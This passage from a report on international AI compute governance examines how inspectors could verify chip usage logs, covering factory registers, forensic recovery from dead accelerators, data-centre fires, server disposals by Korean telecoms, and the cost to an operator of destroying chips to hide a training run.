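A register can't reveal a chip that the operator never listed. The inspector wouldn't expect a log for that chip, so no statistical test of missing logs would count it.

Several proposals therefore start the record at the factory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a physical identifier on each chip, and argues that untraced "ghost chips" would be very hard to make because advanced chip factories are so difficult to build. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would record each chip's owners, transfers and declared use in a central database, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would follow chips until their destruction. Article VI of the draft treaty would have the technical body track new chips from fabrication to installation in a declared cluster.

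A factory's records could still be altered later, by an employee helping smugglers or under pressure from a government. The blogger nacicankaya proposes a cheap protection for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips:

1. TSMC calculates a hash of every chip ID it has on file.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash, the root, is left.
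3. It publishes the root and keeps the IDs secret.
4. If a dispute arises later, it reveals one chip's ID and the few hashes that connect it to the root.

This structure is called a Merkle tree. For a million chips, the proof in the last step takes only about 20 hashes. Changing or deleting any ID would change the root, so the new root would no longer match the published one. Web browsers use the same technique to check the certificates that identify websites. A root published before a dispute is much more credible than a record produced during one.

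For a dead board, the proof would show that TSMC made a chip with that ID. The operator's register should list the same ID, and the two together would make it much harder to pass off a scrap board as a missing accelerator.

The proposal depends on some guesses, however. The post's title makes a stronger claim than its text, which infers from industry practice that TSMC has such a record "in all likelihood". The record might also include dies that failed factory tests and never became products, since the factory burns in the IDs during testing. An inspector who counted every ID as a working chip would then look for accelerators that never existed, so TSMC would have to record which dies it scrapped.

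## Reading the records of a dead accelerator

An inspector may be able to read a dead chip's log before the board is shredded, depending on where the log was stored and which part of the accelerator failed.

### Where an accelerator stores data

An H100's high-bandwidth memory is easily large enough to hold any usage log, but it loses its contents when the power goes off, so a log that has to outlast the chip must be stored elsewhere.

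If a chip takes one snapshot every ten days, as Shavit assumes, it will take about 180 in five years. With 32-byte hashes, a common size, the hashes of all those snapshots would fill only about 6 kilobytes.

Some permanent storage is inside the processor itself. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses in each H100 during manufacture, and that only a security processor on the chip can use it. Storing six kilobytes would take about 47,000 fuses, so fuses would suit a simple counter better than a full log.

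The board also has a small memory of its own, the InfoROM, which NVIDIA's manual for its monitoring tool describes as a persistent store for the GPU's configuration and state. It holds a history of memory errors and a section called the "blackbox". NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines one blackbox value as the total number of seconds the GPU has had its driver (the software the server uses to control it) loaded.

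That total is the nearest thing to a surviving usage log on today's accelerators. It doesn't distinguish training from idling, but it could still expose a false account. If a chip is said to have spent the 90 days since the last inspection in a storeroom, its total shouldn't have risen by 7.8 million seconds. The same tool has an accounting mode that records how long each program ran, which is closer to what an inspector wants, but an administrator can switch it off or clear it, and new entries overwrite the oldest.

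The board's firmware also needs permanent storage. On the older consumer cards that Repair Wiki covers, the firmware is in a separate chip. Different manufacturers' versions of this chip share a pin layout, so they are easy to read with standard equipment. A log could probably be stored there or in the InfoROM. But Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker with physical access can overwrite firmware and change stored settings, so the accelerator chip would have to sign each record to make forgery detectable.

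Finally, the server stores system logs on its own disks. These logs survive a GPU failure, but the operator controls them. The Delta supercomputer's GPU error history came from 202 GB of such logs, according to Cui and colleagues.

### What each kind of failure would leave

Suppose the log is unencrypted and stored in the board's small memory. The table gives what an inspector could probably still read.

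| Failure | Probably still readable | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | The log, through the normal interface | Implied by NVIDIA's replacement rules |
| Management processor | The log, often after a reboot | Reboot documented; permanent failure inferred |
| Power circuit | The log, after a repair or with an outside reader | Inferred |
| Cracked package | The log; the fuses only if the crack missed them | Inferred |
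| Fire | The log after brief heat; perhaps nothing after a long, hot fire | Inferred from phones |
| Water | The log, after cleaning and drying | Inferred from phones |

Failed memory should be the easiest case for reading a chip's records. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, its rules for returning faulty parts, allows a GPU to be replaced for memory rows that can no longer be repaired if a stored flag marks the failure and a diagnostic program confirms it. The program can't run on a dead board, so most GPUs returned for this reason should still respond.

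A fault in the management processor is often temporary, and on Delta a reboot cleared it. If the management processor failed permanently, the driver could no longer start the GPU properly, but the board's memory would probably be intact. A dead power circuit or a cracked processor would have similar effects, except that a power surge could also have damaged the memory.

The log memory can also fail on a healthy chip. When a GPU swaps a faulty row of memory for a spare, it records the repair in the InfoROM, and NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* lists separate error codes for successful and failed attempts to write that record. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* describes a corrupted InfoROM, whose contents the driver treats as unreliable. An inspector should expect a few unreadable logs from working chips.

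The Titan supercomputer gives a rough idea of how often an inspector could read a dead chip's log through the normal interface. In 27% of its older GPUs' recorded failures (1,127 of 4,220), the server had lost contact with the GPU. If every other failed GPU still responded, an inspector with 1,000 dead chips could read about 730 logs, leaving 270 missing. The worked example assumed that nine in ten logs could be read and set its alarm at 187 missing logs, even after allowing for an uncertain failure rate, so an honest operator would have set it off. A laboratory would have to recover about five in eight of the missing logs to bring the total back to nine in ten.

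### Recovering data from a damaged board

Most of the published experience with damaged electronics comes from phones. The sensible order is to start with whatever changes the evidence least.

If the driver can't reach the GPU, the server's management controller may still be able to read some of the InfoROM's memory-repair counts through a separate connection that NVIDIA provides. This connection doesn't always work. In the forum post *GPU has fallen off the bus (Xid 79)*, the owner of a server with eight A100s reported that after a reboot, GPUs had disappeared from both the operating system and the management controller.

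The next step is to connect wires to the board. Help Net Security's *Scientists test forensic methods to acquire data from damaged mobile phones* describes two methods that researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, used on phones. JTAG involves soldering wires to the small metal taps that manufacturers use to test their boards. "Chip-off" means connecting directly to the memory chip's pins, traditionally after removing the chip from the board and putting it in a reader. The pins are delicate, and breaking them can make the data unrecoverable.

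Removing the chip usually requires enough heat to melt solder, which can damage the data. Flash memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and heat makes the charge leak. A reader that applies the usual cut-off between a 0 and a 1 then misreads some cells. Examiners can correct for this by reading the cells again with a shifted cut-off, a technique called read-retry. In *Improving the reliability of chip-off forensic analysis of NAND flash memory devices* (2017), read-retry recovered all the original data from the tested chips as long as they hadn't been heavily used beforehand. Charge also leaks slowly at room temperature, so a dead board shouldn't be left for years before it is examined.

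This result is encouraging for boards that got hot for a few minutes, but it gives little reason for optimism about a board that spent hours in a burning building. Success also depends on the equipment and the sample. Ence, Runs Through and Cantrell study two of the variables in *Chip-Off Success Rate Analysis Comparing Temperature and Chip Type*. Press writes in *NIST Tests Forensic Methods For Getting Data From Damaged Mobile Phones* that experts can "often" recover evidence from phones that criminals smashed, shot, submerged or cooked. "Often" isn't a measured rate, and there appears to be no published recovery rate for accelerators.

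Laboratory imaging is the last resort. The workshop notes in *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* mention an expensive X-ray technique and a form of infrared imaging that may let an examiner inspect a chip's circuits without taking it apart. Either might show whether the wiring is broken, but a picture of the wiring wouldn't reveal a log in flash memory, which stores bits as electric charge. A blown fuse is a physical change and might be easier to see.

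Costs are uncertain too. The closest published price may be the $1,400 to $2,800 that the Shenzhen repair firm charges to fix an NVIDIA AI chip. At that price, laboratory work on 270 boards would cost roughly $380,000 to $760,000 per visit, a small amount compared with the cost of 100,000 accelerators. Reading the other 730 boards through their normal interface would mostly take staff time.

### When the key dies with the chip

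All of this assumes that the inspector can read the log after copying it. If the chip encrypts its log with a key derived from the one in its fuses, it can decrypt the log on request while it works. Once the processor is dead, a laboratory could copy every bit of the log and still be unable to read it.

The operator can't solve this by handing over the key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the private key in its Blackwell GPUs is never exposed to software, firmware or the server. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's security model leaves out attacks that open the chip's package, because NVIDIA considers them highly impractical. An easy way to extract the key would also let an operator sign false logs.

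Phone examiners have the same difficulty. Gillware's *Chip-Off Digital Forensics* warns that removing the memory from an encrypted phone doesn't get around the encryption. This is one reason for interest in moving the original chips to another circuit board, the technique covered in *Forensic recovery via chip transplantation in samsung smartphones* (2025). An accelerator with a failed power circuit might be recoverable this way because its processor still works, but the method wouldn't help if the processor were cracked.

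For Shavit's kind of log, which holds only hashes, the simplest solution is to leave it unencrypted. The log still needs a signature to prove that the chip wrote it, but the manufacturer can keep the matching public key on file, and an inspector can use that key to check the signature without the chip working.

However, a signature doesn't prove that the log is complete. If each record includes the hash of the one before it, an inspector will notice a record missing from the middle, but an operator could still delete the last few unnoticed. Baker and colleagues suggest having the chip sign its current record count, which would expose the deletion but requires a working chip.

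A second copy on a central server that the inspector trusts would close most of that gap, because only records made since the last transmission could be deleted.

Some logs might have to stay secret, for example if they described customers' jobs. The chip could encrypt such a log with a fresh key, encrypt that key with the inspector's public key, and store the result beside the log. The inspector could then use the matching private key, kept somewhere safe, to read the log after the chip had died. This is a form of key escrow. An operator that didn't want the inspector reading logs at will could insist on splitting the private key, so that both sides had to take part in decryption.

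Strong protection against thieves can make logs harder to recover. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that derives a secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in its walls, so that cutting the mesh changes the key. Damage from a forklift accident would presumably change it too. Where theft is the concern, they want tampering to trigger deletion of all data and keys. A log kept only inside such an enclosure could therefore be lost in a genuine accident.

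### Recorders built to survive

Flight recorders show that memory can survive a severe crash if engineers design it to. The industry standard, ED-112, requires the protected memory to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and 30 days at the pressure 6,000 metres under the sea. Investigators read both recorders from Air France Flight 447 in 2011, after the devices had spent nearly two years about 3,900 metres deep in the Atlantic.

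A flight recorder can survive a crash and still lack the final minutes if it lost power first. When Jeju Air Flight 2216 crashed in South Korea in December 2024, both of its recorders had stopped about four minutes earlier, apparently because the aircraft had lost electrical power. To prevent such gaps, newer airliners have a backup power supply for the cockpit voice recorder.

An AI data centre could have something similar. Petrie and Aarne point out that some servers already have a plug-in management module with access to information such as power use, and that operators can replace it without replacing the motherboard. With its own battery, a module like this could keep recording after the GPU or the server's power supply failed. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator send frequent "all OK" signals, and that a missing signal trigger an investigation. These signals would show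 when a chip failed, but not what it had computed. An operator who claimed that a chip died on day 10 would have to explain why it was still sending signals on day 85.

One armoured recorder could serve a rack of 72 GPUs, so 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400. If each recorder cost $20,000 and each GPU $30,000 (both assumed figures), the recorders would add about 1% to the cost of the chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a 1–2% increase in typical circumstances. But an ordinary disk in another city would protect the log from a fire for much less money, so armour makes sense mainly at sites with no outside connection, where Shavit would keep logs on the chip.

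### Does the damage fit the explanation?

Even if a dead board's log is gone, an inspector can still compare the board's condition with the operator's account of how it failed.

An inspector can check the error history. Replacing a faulty row of memory with a spare is permanent for the life of the GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*. The GPU sets its failure flag if, for example, another uncorrectable error occurs in a section of memory that has already had eight rows replaced. If an operator blames worn-out memory but the InfoROM has no repairs on record, the inspector should ask why. A long history of repairs is weaker evidence for the operator's account, because the operator could have deliberately chosen its worst chips to destroy.

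The physical damage can also support or contradict the explanation. Forensic guidance written for accelerators doesn't seem to exist, so the following signs are inferred from how electronics generally fail:

- A failed power component usually leaves burn marks around itself. A surge from the building's supply should damage parts near the power input, and probably some neighbouring boards as well.
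- Fire should leave a pattern across the rack. A charred board from a server with clean cables and intact plastic probably burned somewhere else.
- Water often leaves mineral deposits and corrosion, especially if the board was powered at the time.
- A hole through the processor and its memory chips doesn't match any ordinary failure.

Chipmakers already do some of this work. According to an older NVIDIA guide to returns, the company tries to reproduce the reported failure and find its root cause. Its laboratories would also be best placed to notice a shared defect like Titan's corroded resistors. If the chipmaker had a stake in the result, though, an inspector might want a second laboratory.

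Examining a chip can show what damaged it more easily than whether the damage was intended, because an operator who overheats a chip on purpose produces real heat damage. Safeguards against tampering could make intent even harder to judge. One of Petrie and Aarne's options for disabling a chip after tampering is to discharge capacitors into it, and a false alarm would leave damage like that of a deliberate power surge.

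Inspectors would therefore need to know how often their laboratory gets the answer wrong. The workshop notes suggest adding deliberately altered chips to the examination queue to catch careless examiners. An inspectorate could do the same with boards it had deliberately overheated, soaked or hit with a hammer, mixed with boards that had failed in ordinary service. The results would also give a measured recovery rate to replace the nine in ten assumed in the worked example.

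## Data-centre fires, floods and power failures as causes of mass log loss

A fire can destroy more logs in one evening than ordinary chip failures would in several years. It can also destroy much of the evidence of how it started. The best-documented recent example is the fire on 26 September 2025 at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, run by the National Information Resources Service (NIRS). The centre hosts websites and databases for much of the Korean state.

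### What burned in Daejeon

Workers were moving the lithium-ion batteries of the centre's uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the equipment that keeps servers running when the mains fail. State auditors reported a year later that the workers had switched off only one of eight battery racks and hadn't properly insulated the cables (김, 2026, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*). Sparks between the racks started the fire. NIRS asked firefighters not to spray water because it feared damage to the computers, so they began spraying only at 11:13 pm, about three hours after the fire started.

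Most of the equipment survived. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that the fire hit 96 core systems and that 647 services went down. The day after the fire, RTHK (2025) reported that officials were keeping more than 600 servers switched off to protect their data. The auditors later put the total at 709 systems, so the fire directly hit about 14% of them. The share of servers burnt may be different, but no official count seems to be public. Restoring every service still took 95 days, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

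The biggest known loss was G-Drive, a government file store. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* puts the loss at 858 terabytes and reports that the other 95 systems had backups. But auditors found that NIRS had left both G-Drive and a fire-agency data store out of its backups because the files were large and unstructured, and both are permanently lost. 김's *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* adds that 237 of 690 backup units were in the same room as the originals, and that for some systems the fire destroyed both the originals and the backups.

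Usage logs could easily be lost in the same way. A second copy protects a log from fire only if it is in another building, and even a well-funded state agency kept a third of its backups in the same building as the originals.

### How investigators explained the fire

Firefighters removed all 384 battery packs from the server room. Investigators picked out six that showed signs of sparking, according to Batteries News' *Police probe lithium-ion batteries, conflicting accounts in Daejeon data center fire*, and the National Forensic Service took them for testing. Korea JoongAng Daily's *5 charged over data center fire with discovery of illegal subcontracting* (2025) reports that by late October police had questioned 29 people and booked five for professional negligence.

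Some people suspected a cover-up almost at once. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Eonju* reports that two days after the fire Lee, a ruling-party lawmaker, listed theories that North Korea had started it to hide a cyberattack and that the government had burned its own data centre to hide unfavourable information. Lee called them fake news, and Kang (2025), in *Korean National Police Agency Monitors False Information on 'NIRS Fire'*, reported that police would investigate people who spread false claims. Neither response would have persuaded a sceptic. The physical evidence and the interviews answered the suspicion better, because they pointed to particular workers, live battery racks and a mistake that could plausibly start a fire.

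Some details of the case would still look bad to a suspicious inspector. In 2024, NIRS had refused to let fire inspectors into its server rooms, including the one that later burned, saying they were a security zone. Soon after the fire, the interior ministry said that regular inspections had found no problems, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Fire Targets "Aged Battery" as Police Launch Dedicated Investigation Team*. The main contractors had also falsified employment records to hide illegal subcontracting, but apparently lied about nothing else. An inspector who treated any lie after a fire as proof of arson would often be wrong.

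The official cause isn't certain either. 세계일보's *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다* reports that the auditors "presumed" the fire began with the live racks and the uninsulated cable ends. *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (최, 2026) reports that the government now plans to close the Daejeon centre, so the building won't be available for re-examination indefinitely.

### Burnt equipment and equipment that only lost power

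In March 2021, a fire at the French cloud company OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg destroyed one of the site's four data centres and four of the twelve rooms in another. The remaining two were undamaged but lost power. Some customers lost data permanently because they had no copy elsewhere. OVHcloud's founder said that the fire appeared to involve two uninterruptible power supply (UPS) units, one of which a supplier had serviced the day before.

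A fire in New Delhi in June 2026 burned a smaller share of a data centre. Reuters' *STT, Tata Delhi data centre fire leaves clients fearing decades of data* (2026) reports the owner's initial assessment that the fire had affected one data hall while the rest of the site kept running. One customer feared it had lost more than 20 years of data. Another, an internet provider, said the fire had affected tracking data that law enforcement used to monitor illegal activity online. Such data is fairly similar to a usage log.

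Other disasters cut power to the servers but do them little damage. EPRI's *Failure Event*, an entry in a database of battery accidents, describes a 2022 fire in the basement of a data centre in Pangyo, South Korea. The fire service cut power to the whole building, which took down services of the internet company Kakao. Floods can also cut power without reaching the servers. When Hurricane Sandy flooded basements in Manhattan in 2012, some data centres lost the pumps that fed their generators, while the servers upstairs stayed dry.

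Suppose a fire at a site with 20,000 accelerators burns 14% of them, the same share as the systems burnt in Daejeon. About 2,800 logs might be unreadable, depending on what a laboratory can recover from burnt memory. The other 17,200 chips would only lose power, and any logs in permanent storage would survive. An operator that reported all 20,000 logs lost would have to explain the loss of the other 17,200, unless they were in ordinary memory, which a power cut erases.

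All four fires began in or near batteries or other backup-power equipment, and at least two followed recent work on that equipment. A fire that started among the accelerators would therefore be more unusual. But a fire's starting point is weak evidence of whether it was deliberate, because anyone staging one could read the same reports and start it in the batteries.

### Two telecoms companies that got rid of servers

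An operator that wants to destroy records can do so without a fire by scrapping the servers that hold them, as companies routinely do with old ones. South Korea had two such cases in the same year as the Daejeon fire, both at telecoms companies that hackers had attacked.

The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), found that KT had discovered malware on its servers in March 2024 and told no authority (PIPC, 2026). In April 2025, during checks prompted by a breach at another carrier, KT deleted logs from 10 servers. It later told the PIPC that it had no data about the infected machines. Forensic examiners then found traces of the deletion, and after the deadline KT handed over logs that it had kept separately.

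KT had also scrapped servers after the hacking magazine *Phrack* warned of a possible breach. Asia Business Daily's *KT Knew of 43 Malware-Infected Servers but Failed to Report* says investigators found that KT scrapped two servers on 1 August 2025, four on 6 August and two on 13 August. The science ministry accused KT of giving false information about when it had disposed of them (Dissent, 2025, *Gov't seeks police probe of KT for allegedly obstructing data breach investigation*). KT had backup logs for the scrapped servers but didn't report them until 18 September.

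The disposal alone would have proved little, but it looked like concealment because KT already knew about the infections, gave the wrong dates and held copies it hadn't mentioned. KT's false statements were about the evidence itself, whereas the contractors' false records in Daejeon were about who employed the workers. KT's false statements still don't establish that it scrapped the servers to hide something. Police searched its offices to investigate that, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Conduct Search and Seizure at Pangyo and Bangbae Offices*. The PIPC decided in 2026 to file a criminal complaint, which is only an accusation.

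Because the logs were missing, the PIPC couldn't determine what had happened on 38 infected servers. It fined KT 53.979 billion won, but for weak safeguards that allowed a different breach, in which criminals used rogue mobile base stations.

The other company, LG Uplus, reinstalled the operating systems on the relevant servers and scrapped them on 25 August 2025, 16 days before the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) opened its investigation. An (2026) explains in *Personal Information Protection Commission Requests Investigation into LG Uplus* that Korea's privacy law punishes obstruction only after an investigation has begun, so the PIPC had to refer the case to the police under general criminal law. The PIPC now wants fines of 3% of revenue for destroying evidence, and penalties that apply before an investigation starts. A chip treaty with the same loophole would give operators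 an incentive to destroy logs before an investigation begins.

### How surprising a fire before an inspection would be

No one seems to have published a rate for fires that destroy all or a large part of a data centre. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports an increase in incidents in the Energy Incident Register, but it combines fires with power failures, and most power failures presumably destroy nothing.

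Three well-known fires, in Strasbourg, Daejeon and New Delhi, each destroyed at least one data hall in the six years from 2021 to 2026. If ten such fires happen for every one that makes international news, there are about five a year. With roughly 10,000 data centres in the world, that is about one site in 2,000 each year. This is a crude estimate, and the true rate could easily be ten times higher or lower.

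At that rate, the chance of an accidental fire at a particular site in the 30 days before a particular inspection is

1/2,000 × 30/365 ≈ 1 in 24,000

Judging an operator by this would be the prosecutor's fallacy again, however damning it looks, because staged fires are rare too. Suppose one operator in 100 is hiding something, and one in 100 of those would burn down a site in a given year. (Both figures are invented, and each operator has one site.) There would then be 1 staged fire per 10,000 sites a year and 5 accidental ones, so one fire in six would be staged.

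How much a fire's timing changes that estimate depends on how often inspectors visit. If they come every quarter on a known date, the 30-day periods before their visits cover about a third of the year, so about a third of accidental fires would fall in those periods. The table assumes that every staged fire also falls in them, which makes timing as informative as it could be.

| Inspections | Suspicious period | Accidental fires that fall in it | Chance that such a fire was staged |
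|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter, date known | 30 days before each visit | 33% | 38% |
| Once a year, date known | 30 days before the visit | 8% | 71% |
| Four a year, two days' notice | The two days after notice | 2% | 90% |

A fire soon after a surprise notice is therefore much stronger evidence of concealment than one before a scheduled visit. It still isn't proof, and the percentages would fall sharply if operators hardly ever burned their own sites. Operators have a reason not to, because staging a fire would cost far more than losing a few chips.

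Inspectors should settle in advance which dates count as suspicious, as with the tests on missing logs, because most large companies have something important happening in any given month. The Strasbourg fire, for example, came two days after OVHcloud announced that it was preparing to list its shares.

### Evidence that separates an accident from a pretext

| Evidence | Fits an accident | Fits a pretext |
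|---|---|---|
| Fire-service findings | A fault or recent work where the fire began | Fuel or tampering where the fire began |
| Insurer's inquiry | The insurer investigates and pays | The operator makes no claim, or the insurer suspects arson |
| Power-company records | Normal demand until the fire | Demand drops days earlier, as if chips had left |
| Wreckage counted by serial number | Almost every registered board turns up | Many boards are missing or are the wrong model |
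| Logs copied elsewhere | Copying continued until the fire | Copying stopped shortly before |
| Timing | No link to an inspection | The fire follows a surprise notice |

A fire-service investigation may never establish the cause of a fire. After a cold-storage warehouse burned in Los Angeles in June 2026, investigators traced the origin to part of the roof near solar panels. CBS News' *Boyle Heights warehouse fire had "undetermined cause"* reports that they identified an "electrical event" there but couldn't establish what had caused it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigation fails to find cause of massive Boyle Heights fire* (2026), a technician who had been on the roof didn't answer investigators' questions, and an executive from his company passed on his account. The warehouse operator, which had already sued the solar company, claimed that the report proved it right. The operator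 had finished demolishing the damaged structure more than two weeks before the fire department published its conclusion.

After a fire, an inspector's most urgent job is probably to secure the accelerator boards before anyone clears the site. Firefighters in Daejeon recovered every battery pack from the server room, and inspectors could probably do the same with accelerators after most fires. Burned accelerators leave their boards behind, so an operator that registered 20,000 of them should still have close to 20,000 boards. If 500 are missing, even a convincing cause for the fire doesn't explain where they went. Finding all 20,000 would show that the operator hadn't moved its chips to another building, even if the cause of the fire was never found.

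A full count of the chips doesn't show what they had been computing. An operator with a secret run could lose that run's logs in a genuine accident, and only copies stored elsewhere would help much then. The lack of a copy isn't suspicious in itself, because NIRS had left G-Drive without one for an ordinary technical reason. It would be more suspicious if a copying system had worked for two years and stopped the week before the fire.

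Utility power records are useful evidence because the operator doesn't control the meter. At 700 watts each, 20,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If most of them had been removed before the fire, the metered load should have dropped, although it would also drop sharply if the chips were idle. Investigators can also use the records to check a claim that a surge destroyed the chips, since a surge from the grid should have affected neighbours too.

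An insurer would be useful to investigators because it loses money if it accepts a false claim. But state facilities often have no commercial insurance, and the fire service, police and auditors may all work for the government under suspicion. The auditors in Daejeon were willing to embarrass their own government, but a rival state would be unlikely to rely on that and would want its own experts at the site before the wreckage was cleared. Such access may be impossible after a military attack, as at Iran's bombed nuclear sites.

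### Why disasters need a separate count

Averaging disasters into the baseline doesn't work. Take the operator with 100,000 chips and suppose they are spread evenly over five sites. At one destructive fire per 2,000 sites a year, and with every chip at the site lost, the expected loss from fires in 90 days is

5 × 1/2,000 × 90/365 × 20,000 ≈ 12 chips

Adding 12 to a baseline of 1,000 barely changes it. But in the rare quarter with a fire, the operator loses thousands of logs, which sets off the alarm even if the threshold is 1,830 to allow for an uncertain failure rate. Raising the threshold enough to excuse the loss of a whole site would be far worse, because the operator could then withhold another 20,000 logs in any quarter without a fire. In 90 days, 20,000 H100s could do 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Shavit projected for a Chinchilla-1T training run.

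It makes more sense to take the damaged site out of the count and investigate it separately. The ordinary test still applies to the other 80,000 chips, with a baseline of 800. At the damaged site, the inspector excuses missing logs only from boards that the disaster demonstrably ruined, and reads the rest once the power is back.

An operator could then call a small loss a disaster to keep it out of the ordinary count. One that reported 200 chips ruined by a burst pipe every quarter could hide more than the 130 or so H100s needed to finish a 10^24 FLOP run in that time. The rules could require outside evidence, such as a fire-service callout or a utility's record of a surge, before a loss counts as a disaster. They could also require a running total of each operator's disasters, since a site that floods four times in a year needs an explanation even if each flood was real.

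## Would anyone destroy chips to hide a training run? The costs

AI chips are expensive, and an operator that destroys thousands of them still has to explain where they went. Suppose the operator has just finished a forbidden training run and the chips' logs can prove it. Destroying the chips pays only if

V + U < K

- V is the value of the chips it would lose.
- U is the expected penalty for a loss it can't explain, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting it.
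- K is the expected penalty for keeping the chips and letting inspectors sample their logs.

The cost of the training itself isn't in the inequality, because the operator has already spent that money either way.

### What the chips for a large run are worth

The projected Chinchilla-1T run needs 1.47 million H100-days, which is about 16,300 chips for 90 days or 4,030 for a year. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. At that price, the chips would be worth about $510 million for the 90-day run and $126 million for the year-long one.

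A real run would need more chips, because chips never reach their peak speed in training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that the main stage of training uses 15–35% of the peak. GPT-4's reported 32–36% is at the top of that range. The table uses 35% and adds xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 as the largest known training run and estimates used 246 million H100-hours. The last column shows the cost of renting the same chip-hours at $2.74 each, the mid-October transaction price in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

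| Run | Chips | Value of the chips | Cost of renting them for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-1T, full speed, 90 days | 16,300 | $510 million | $97 million |
| Chinchilla-1T, full speed, one year | 4,030 | $126 million | $97 million |
| Chinchilla-1T, 35% of peak, 90 days | 46,700 | $1.5 billion | $280 million |
| Chinchilla-1T, 35% of peak, one year | 11,500 | $360 million | $280 million |
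| Grok 4, if it took 90 days | 114,000 | $3.6 billion | $670 million |
| Grok 4, if it took one year | 28,100 | $880 million | $670 million |

The chips are worth about five times what it would cost to rent them for a 90-day run, but only 1.3 times the rental cost for a year-long run. The size of the run doesn't affect this ratio, so destroying the chips is cheapest, relative to the rental cost, for an operator that trains slowly on a few chips.

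A secret model could be worth more than any of these sums. According to SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage*, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter, as demand for its Claude models grew. That increase of over $16 billion a year would pay for the chips in any row of the table. But revenue isn't profit, and a company would have trouble openly selling a model it wasn't allowed to train.

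The operator might also have more to hide than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies. Most of the rest went to work such as experiments and generating training data. If the rules covered some of that work, the operator would have to lose more chips to hide it.

Small forbidden runs are cheap to hide. About 130 H100s, worth about $4 million, could finish a run at the draft treaty's upper limit in 90 days. The slack in the worked example is 830 chips, worth about $26 million. An operator that stayed within that slack wouldn't set off the alarm, so U would be close to zero.

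### Whether old chips keep their value

V is what the chips are worth on the day the operator destroys them, which may be much less than it paid. Companies commonly write off AI chips over five or six years. If a $31,250 chip is written off in equal yearly amounts over six years, it is worth about $5,200 after five.

Some critics think chips actually lose value much faster. CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that there are too few buyers for the enormous number of used chips coming onto the market, and that a company short of electricity will want to replace old chips with new ones that earn more from the same power. If so, a chip could be nearly worthless to its owner while it still works perfectly.

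So far, though, demand for older GPUs has held up. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100s, which launched in 2020, on a contract running into 2029. One reason is that many older buildings can supply only about 20 kilowatts to a rack, while NVIDIA's newest racks need 120 or more, so new chips can't simply replace the old ones. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which rents for every GPU model it tracked were 9% to 143% above what a six-year decline would imply.

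Electricity isn't much of a reason to switch off an H100 either. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the chip uses about 1.3 kilowatts on average during training, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 10 to 26 cents an hour, compared with a rent of $2.74 an hour.

CoreWeave and Andreessen Horowitz both benefit when chips hold their value, and a shortage can end. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* estimates that the 9,600 A100s in a retired cluster are worth about $24 million, or $2,500 each. If H100s fell to that price, the 4,030 chips from the year-long run would be worth $10 million instead of $126 million. An operator could also save a secret run for the last months before a planned replacement, when scrapping the chips would look normal. The easiest protection against this is to read the logs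 before approving any chip for retirement.

### How many chips an inspector has to read

K depends on how likely the inspector is to find an incriminating log. Shavit calculates how many chips the inspector has to check in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × Tm / T

Here s is the number of chips to inspect, p the chance of detection the inspector wants, H the size of the run in FLOP, a the FLOP one chip does in a day, T the length of the run in days, C the number of chips in the fleet, f the number of snapshots each chip saves per day, and Tm the length of the monitoring period in days.

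The formula is easier to follow with numbers. Take the year-long run in a fleet of 100,000 chips:

1. H / (a × T) is the number of chips in the run, or 4,030. That is about 4% of the fleet.
2. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a 30-day period.
3. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.8% chance of exposing the run.
4. The chance that 60 random chips all fail to expose it is 0.962^60, or about 10%.

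So about 60 inspections a year, or five a month, give a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 60 inspections would take one person about three weeks. If the chips ran at 35% of peak, the operator would need 11,500 of them and 20 inspections would be enough. Inefficient training requires more chips, which makes a run easier to catch and more expensive to hide.

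The 90% figure applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot from before the run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, so a run that stops just past the limit would probably escape detection.

### Destroying only some of the chips

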